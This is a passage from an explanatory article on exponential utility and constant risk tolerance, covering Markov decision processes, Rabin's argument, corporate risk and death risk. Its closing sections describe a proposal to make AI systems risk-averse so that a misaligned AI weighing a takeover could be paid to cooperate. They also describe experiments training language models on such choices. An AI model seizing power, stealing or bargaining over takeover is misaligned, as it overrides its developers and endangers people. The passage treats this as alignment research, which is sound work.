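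Samuelson said his colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at a hundredth of the stakes, winning $2 or losing $1 each time. At a risk tolerance of $200, that series is worth $49.44. One full-sized toss shared equally among 100 people who each have that risk tolerance has the same total value. Dividing a risk makes it more attractive, while adding copies only multiplies its value by the number of copies.

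### Decisions in sequence

Suppose a person tosses a coin for $100 or nothing and must then choose between $43 and a second toss on the same terms. With exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $100, they take the $43 whether they won or lost the first toss, since a toss is worth $37.99 to them. The whole sequence is worth $37.99 + $43 = $80.99. A person with logarithmic utility and $100 would take the $43 after losing the first toss. After winning it, they would have $200 and would choose the second toss, which would be worth $44.95 to them.

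Howard and Matheson used this simplification in their 1972 article on Markov decision processes. Let V(i, n) be the certain equivalent of being in state i with n steps left. Let r(i, a) be the reward for action a in that state, and p(j | i, a) the probability that the process moves to state j. Then

V(i, n) = max over a of { r(i, a) − ρ ln Σⱼ p(j | i, a) exp(−V(j, n − 1)/ρ) }.

The term with the logarithm is the certain equivalent of a deal whose outcomes are the values of the possible next states. Because the reward is a fixed sum, the delta property allows it to be added outside that term. Value iteration starts with V(j, 0) = 0 and works back one step at a time. For processes that never end, Howard and Matheson adapted policy iteration to find the fixed policy with the highest "certain equivalent gain", the long-run certain equivalent per step.

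With most other utility functions, the calculation must also keep track of past winnings. If there are ten states and each reward is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $100, the winnings before the last of 50 steps could be any whole number of dollars from $0 to $4,900. A table of best actions for that step may need 49,010 entries instead of ten. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add the running total to the state and call it "stock". This lets them handle many other objectives. They used it to train a single agent that could reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

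Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, studied processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They proved that, among measures of total reward that change continuously with the distribution of rewards, only the mean and the exponential certain equivalents can always be optimised exactly by working backwards from state to state. Rescaled versions of these measures also qualify, but they rank policies identically.

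Their proof parallels the one for the delta property. Working backwards requires that mixing two options with the same third one never reverses a preference, which leads to expected utility. It also requires that adding a constant to both options never reverses a preference, which leaves only linear and exponential utility functions. The median fails the first requirement, so working backwards cannot be relied on to optimise it. Tracking the whole distribution of future rewards at every step doesn't help.

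Discounting makes planning harder because it multiplies future rewards, and the delta property covers only additions. By Shachter and Mandelbaum's scaling rule, a person with a risk tolerance of $100 who discounts by 10% a step should plan for the tenth step from now as if their risk tolerance were $287. The best action in a given state can therefore change over time, even if the process itself does not. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, by Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, gives methods that come as close to the best value as the user wants. The resulting policies stop changing after a certain number of periods.

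Many people would rather state a goal, such as keeping the chance of a loss low, than choose a risk tolerance. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by finding the best policy for every risk tolerance at once. It proves that there are finitely many such policies, each best over one or more ranges of risk tolerance. In randomly generated processes, crossing from one range to the next almost always changes the action in just one state at one time.

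Marthe and colleagues then choose among these policies with a bound on the chance that the total reward X is no more than a threshold T. In terms of certain equivalents, for any positive ρ,

P(X ≤ T) ≤ exp((T − CE(X))/ρ).

They look for the policy and risk tolerance that minimize the right side. This policy may not be the best for the original goal, because the bound can be loose. For Samuelson's 100 tosses and a threshold of zero, the bound is smallest at a risk tolerance of about $433. That bound on the chance of a loss is 0.35%, about eight times the true chance of 0.04%.

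## Does it still hold when the stakes are large?

A risk-averse person can satisfy the delta property at any stakes, but the choices it requires get stranger as the stakes grow, because exponential utility levels off.

### The ceiling

Take an even chance of losing L or gaining G. A person with exponential utility accepts it only if

½ exp(L/ρ) + ½ exp(−G/ρ) < 1.

The first term reaches 1 when exp(L/ρ) = 2, and the second is always above zero, however large G is. So no gain compensates for an even chance of losing ρ ln 2 (about 0.69ρ) or more.

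The same ceiling applies to deals that cannot lose money. At a risk tolerance of $100, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $37.99. Raising the prize to $1,000 increases the value to $69.31, and raising it further to $1 billion adds less than a cent. Kim, the host in the party problem, has a risk tolerance of 50/ln 2, so her ceiling is exactly $50, and she would rather have $50 than an even chance of a billion dollars.

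If the chance of losing is q, the limit on the loss becomes ρ ln(1/q). This is 2.3ρ for a 10% chance and 13.8ρ for a chance of one in a million. A person with a risk tolerance of $100 would therefore refuse a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,382, even if they would otherwise win a fortune.

### Rabin's argument

This matters because ordinary caution about small bets implies that people's risk tolerances are small. Matthew Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) shows that anyone who maximises expected utility and refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. The theorem assumes only that more money is better and that the utility curve never steepens as wealth rises.

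The refusal means that the next $110 adds no more utility than the last $100 did, so on average a dollar of the gain is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar of the loss. If the person would also refuse the bet when $210 richer, the value of a dollar shrinks by at least the same factor again, and so on. Because the values shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, even an infinite gain adds only a finite amount of utility.

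With exponential utility the limit is tighter. A person who refuses the $100/$110 bet must have a risk tolerance of at most about $1,100, and so must also refuse any bet with an even chance of losing about $763, no matter how much they could win. Rabin also cites Bengt Hansson's example of a person with constant absolute risk aversion who is indifferent between $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing. This person would take the $7 over a 38% chance of any prize, however large.

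Someone who accepts the delta property can't make the common objection that Rabin assumes too much. The objection is that somebody may refuse the bet today without being committed to refusing it as a millionaire. With logarithmic utility, for example, a person refuses the $100/$110 bet only if they have $1,100 or less. Under the delta property, however, a single refusal commits a person to refusing at every level of wealth.

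Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, reply that expected utility theory doesn't specify what the outcomes are. Rabin takes them to be levels of total wealth, but they could be amounts of income. Cox and Sadiraj give a utility function for income, y, that equals y^0.9 for incomes of $1 or more and 0.1 + 0.9y below that. The function doesn't depend on wealth, so a person who has it refuses the $100/$110 bet however rich they are, but would accept an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412.

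This preserves expected utility but not the delta property. The $100/$110 bet is worth −$11.86 to the person in the example. Adding $1,000 to both outcomes makes it worth $1,004.45, a rise of about $1,016 rather than the $1,000 the delta property requires. Money added to the deal changes their income, but money added to their bank account does not. Their choices can therefore be independent of wealth and still violate the delta property. If the property did hold for deals over income, the utility of income would be linear or exponential, and the ceiling would return for anyone risk-averse.

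Rabin attributes people's refusal of small bets to loss aversion, meaning that they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Cox and Sadiraj doubt that this settles the matter, because they can construct a similar problem using only gains. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, also extend Rabin's reasoning to general theories that drop expected utility.

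Someone who wants to keep the delta property should assess their risk tolerance at large stakes. Susan, whose answer about a $2 bet gave her a risk tolerance of $1.44, would have to refuse an even chance of losing $1 or winning a million. A person with a risk tolerance of $50,000 can accept an even chance of losing up to $34,657 if the possible gain is big enough. But they must be almost neutral about small risks, accepting an even chance of losing $100 or winning $100.21.

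### Wealth and the size of a company

Even a well-chosen risk tolerance may not suit a person whose wealth changes a great deal. Suppose an investor divides their money between a safe asset and shares. The safe return on their whole wealth is a fixed sum, so under the delta property it doesn't affect the decision. If the shares' extra return is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the best amount to invest in them is ρm/s². With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 20%, that amount equals ρ, so an investor with a risk tolerance of $50,000 would put $50,000 into shares whether they owned $100,000 or $100 million. With logarithmic utility, they would invest a constant fraction of their wealth.

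Howard's own work with companies suggests that risk tolerance grows with size. In 1988 he reported the risk tolerances of three oil and chemical companies, which he had assessed in the mid-1970s. Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, reproduces the figures:

| Company | Risk tolerance ($ million) | Book value of equity ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
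| B | 1,000 | 6,500 | 0.15 |
| C | 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.17 |

Howard suggested setting risk tolerance at one-sixth of equity as a starting point. The comparison covers only three companies, and because it looks at them at one time, it doesn't show how any company's risk tolerance would change as it grew. Still, if company A followed the rule while its equity doubled, its risk tolerance would double too, which would violate the delta property. Under the rule, a company with exponential utility would also refuse an even chance of losing 11.6% of its equity, however large the possible gain.

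Researchers disagree about how large a company's risk tolerance should be. Bickel calculates that ExxonMobil's in 2005 would have been $18.5 billion under a rule of one-sixth of book equity, but $70.4 billion under a rule of one-fifth of the equity's market value. Smith (2004) argues in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* that large companies with diversified shareholders should have much larger risk tolerances than decision analysts usually recommend. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a company bears only that fraction of its risks, so they want the company to use their own risk tolerance divided by s. For example, a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $50,000 who owns a millionth of the shares would want the company's risk tolerance to be $50 billion.

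Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978), in *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, fitted curves to 30 utility functions that earlier researchers had assessed for individuals, including oil prospectors, contractors, a grain farmer and a college professor. Where people were risk-averse about gains, a power function usually fitted better than an exponential one. Under such a power function, absolute risk aversion falls as the gain increases, contrary to the delta property. Where they were risk-averse about losses, the exponential function usually fitted better. But the curves describe changes in wealth or returns on investment, so they don't show directly what happens as people become richer.

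### Small ranges and other curves

A decision analyst can accept all this and still use exponential utility, because the property only has to hold over the range of the deal being considered. For someone with logarithmic utility and $10,000, adding $50 to both outcomes of the toss for $100 or nothing raises its value by $50.0006. If the toss is for $10,000 or nothing, adding $5,000 to both outcomes raises its value by $5,222.78.

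For logarithmic utility, risk tolerance equals wealth, so the natural substitute here is an exponential function with a risk tolerance of $10,000. For each loss, the table shows the smallest gain that would make a 50-50 gamble acceptable under each function.

| Possible loss | Gain needed, logarithmic utility | Gain needed, exponential utility |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $101.01 | $101.01 |
| $1,000 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
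| $3,000 | $4,286 | $4,306 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,462 |
| $6,500 | $18,571 | $24,715 |
| $7,000 | $23,333 | No gain is enough |
| $9,000 | $90,000 | No gain is enough |

The substitute is accurate to within half a percent for losses up to 30% of wealth. It is poor once losses reach 65% of wealth, and past the ceiling it gives a different kind of answer. An analyst can therefore check whether possible losses are small compared with the risk tolerance before relying on the property.

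For bigger decisions, Howard and Abbas's textbook offers logarithmic utility and a wider family in which risk tolerance is a linear function of wealth, ρ(w) = ρ₀ + ηw. A slope η of zero gives exponential utility, and a slope of one gives logarithmic utility, with wealth measured from a suitable starting point. Utility has an upper limit if η is less than one and rises without limit otherwise. A company whose risk tolerance was always one-sixth of its equity would have the utility function −w^(−5). It would take larger risks as it grew, but at any size it would refuse an even chance of losing 13% of its equity, however large the possible gain.

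David Bell's alternative adds a linear term to the exponential, as in u(w) = w − b·exp(−w/c), with b and c positive. The linear term removes the ceiling on utility. The exponential term matters most when a person is poor and fades as they become richer, leaving them almost risk-neutral. Adding wealth can reverse this person's preference between two deals at most once. A gift of money could therefore lead a host with this utility to move the party from the house to the porch, as the host with logarithmic utility did.

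### Risks of death

The ceiling also explains why no payment could persuade the decision maker in Howard's 1984 model to accept more than about a 10% chance of death. Suppose death has a utility of 0 and the utility of being alive approaches 1 as wealth grows. If the person's present life has a utility of 0.9, accepting a probability p of death in return for unlimited money has an expected utility of 1 − p, which is less than 0.9 when p exceeds 10%.

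The price climbs steeply as the risk approaches the 10% limit. In this example, the person would want about 0.1ρ to accept a 1% chance of death, 0.64ρ for 5%, 2.2ρ for 9% and 4.5ρ for 9.9%. For very small risks, the price is about 9ρ times the probability, so an analyst who assumed the same rate for larger risks would price a 10% risk at 0.9ρ. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, because enough money could compensate for any risk short of certain death if death had a finite utility.

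### Where the ceiling is useful

Howard's model limits the risks a person would accept for any amount of money, which many would consider an advantage. A recent proposal for AI systems depends on a similar limit. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems to approximate constant absolute risk aversion over their own resources. They are concerned that a misaligned system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, might try to seize power. Developers could pay it to cooperate, but if it were risk-neutral and thought a takeover had an even chance of success, they would have to offer it more than half the universe.

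Now give the system exponential utility with a risk tolerance of $100. Suppose a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, and it believes the developers will pay with probability q and a takeover will succeed with probability p. It prefers to cooperate if the payment exceeds

ρ ln(q/(q − p)).

With q at 51% and p at 50%, a payment of $394 is enough, however large the prize for taking over. Forethought converts this to a wage of about 10 cents a day. At a risk tolerance of $1 million, the payment would be $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very capable systems. A risk tolerance can also be too low, because the system might then steal a trivial sum it was almost sure to get away with rather than accept a larger but less certain payment.

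Other functions also level off, so the ceiling alone isn't a reason to choose exponential utility. Forethought gives further reasons that come from the delta property. A system that satisfies it doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. Trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the system owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts the money of other copies of itself. Repeating a bet doesn't make the system less cautious, because the value of several independent bets is the sum of their separate values. The system also maximises expected utility, so nobody can exploit it with the usual sequences of trades that leave an inconsistent agent worse off.

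The most serious limitation is that the formula gives no answer when p is at least q. No payment will satisfy a system that considers a successful takeover more likely than being paid. Forethought accepts this and expects the method to help mainly with earlier systems, which could reveal their misalignment or do safety research in return for payment.

Another objection is that exponential utility has no floor for losses. A system that valued paperclips in this way could give up an almost certain gain of any number of good ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 bad ones. It might therefore disobey instructions that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe, or give in to threats. Forethought replies that the system could use payment to soften a catastrophe, and that it values doing so almost as much as preventing one. But Forethought advises against combining this risk attitude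 with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

Training poses a separate problem, because developers can offer only small gambles and need the caution to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices and then tested it at astronomical stakes. Before training, it chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. The rate afterwards depended on the method:

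| Training method | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of the right choice | About 70% |
| Worked examples that include exact ties | About 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | 39% |

The caution carried over, at least partly, across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But even with the best methods, the model chose a risky option about 30% of the time, which they consider too often for a reliable safeguard. A high cooperation rate also shows only that a model is cautious, because many utility functions that don't satisfy the delta property would produce the same choices.

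In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this attitude to risk as part of a model's character. They described an agent with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $100, then trained four models to behave as if they were always given that description. They tested the models on the task in new formats, such as choices made through a software tool or probabilities expressed in words. The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

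Dhoot and colleagues also included gambles close to the point of indifference, which test whether a model has learned the intended degree of risk aversion. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every one of them. The training also strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.
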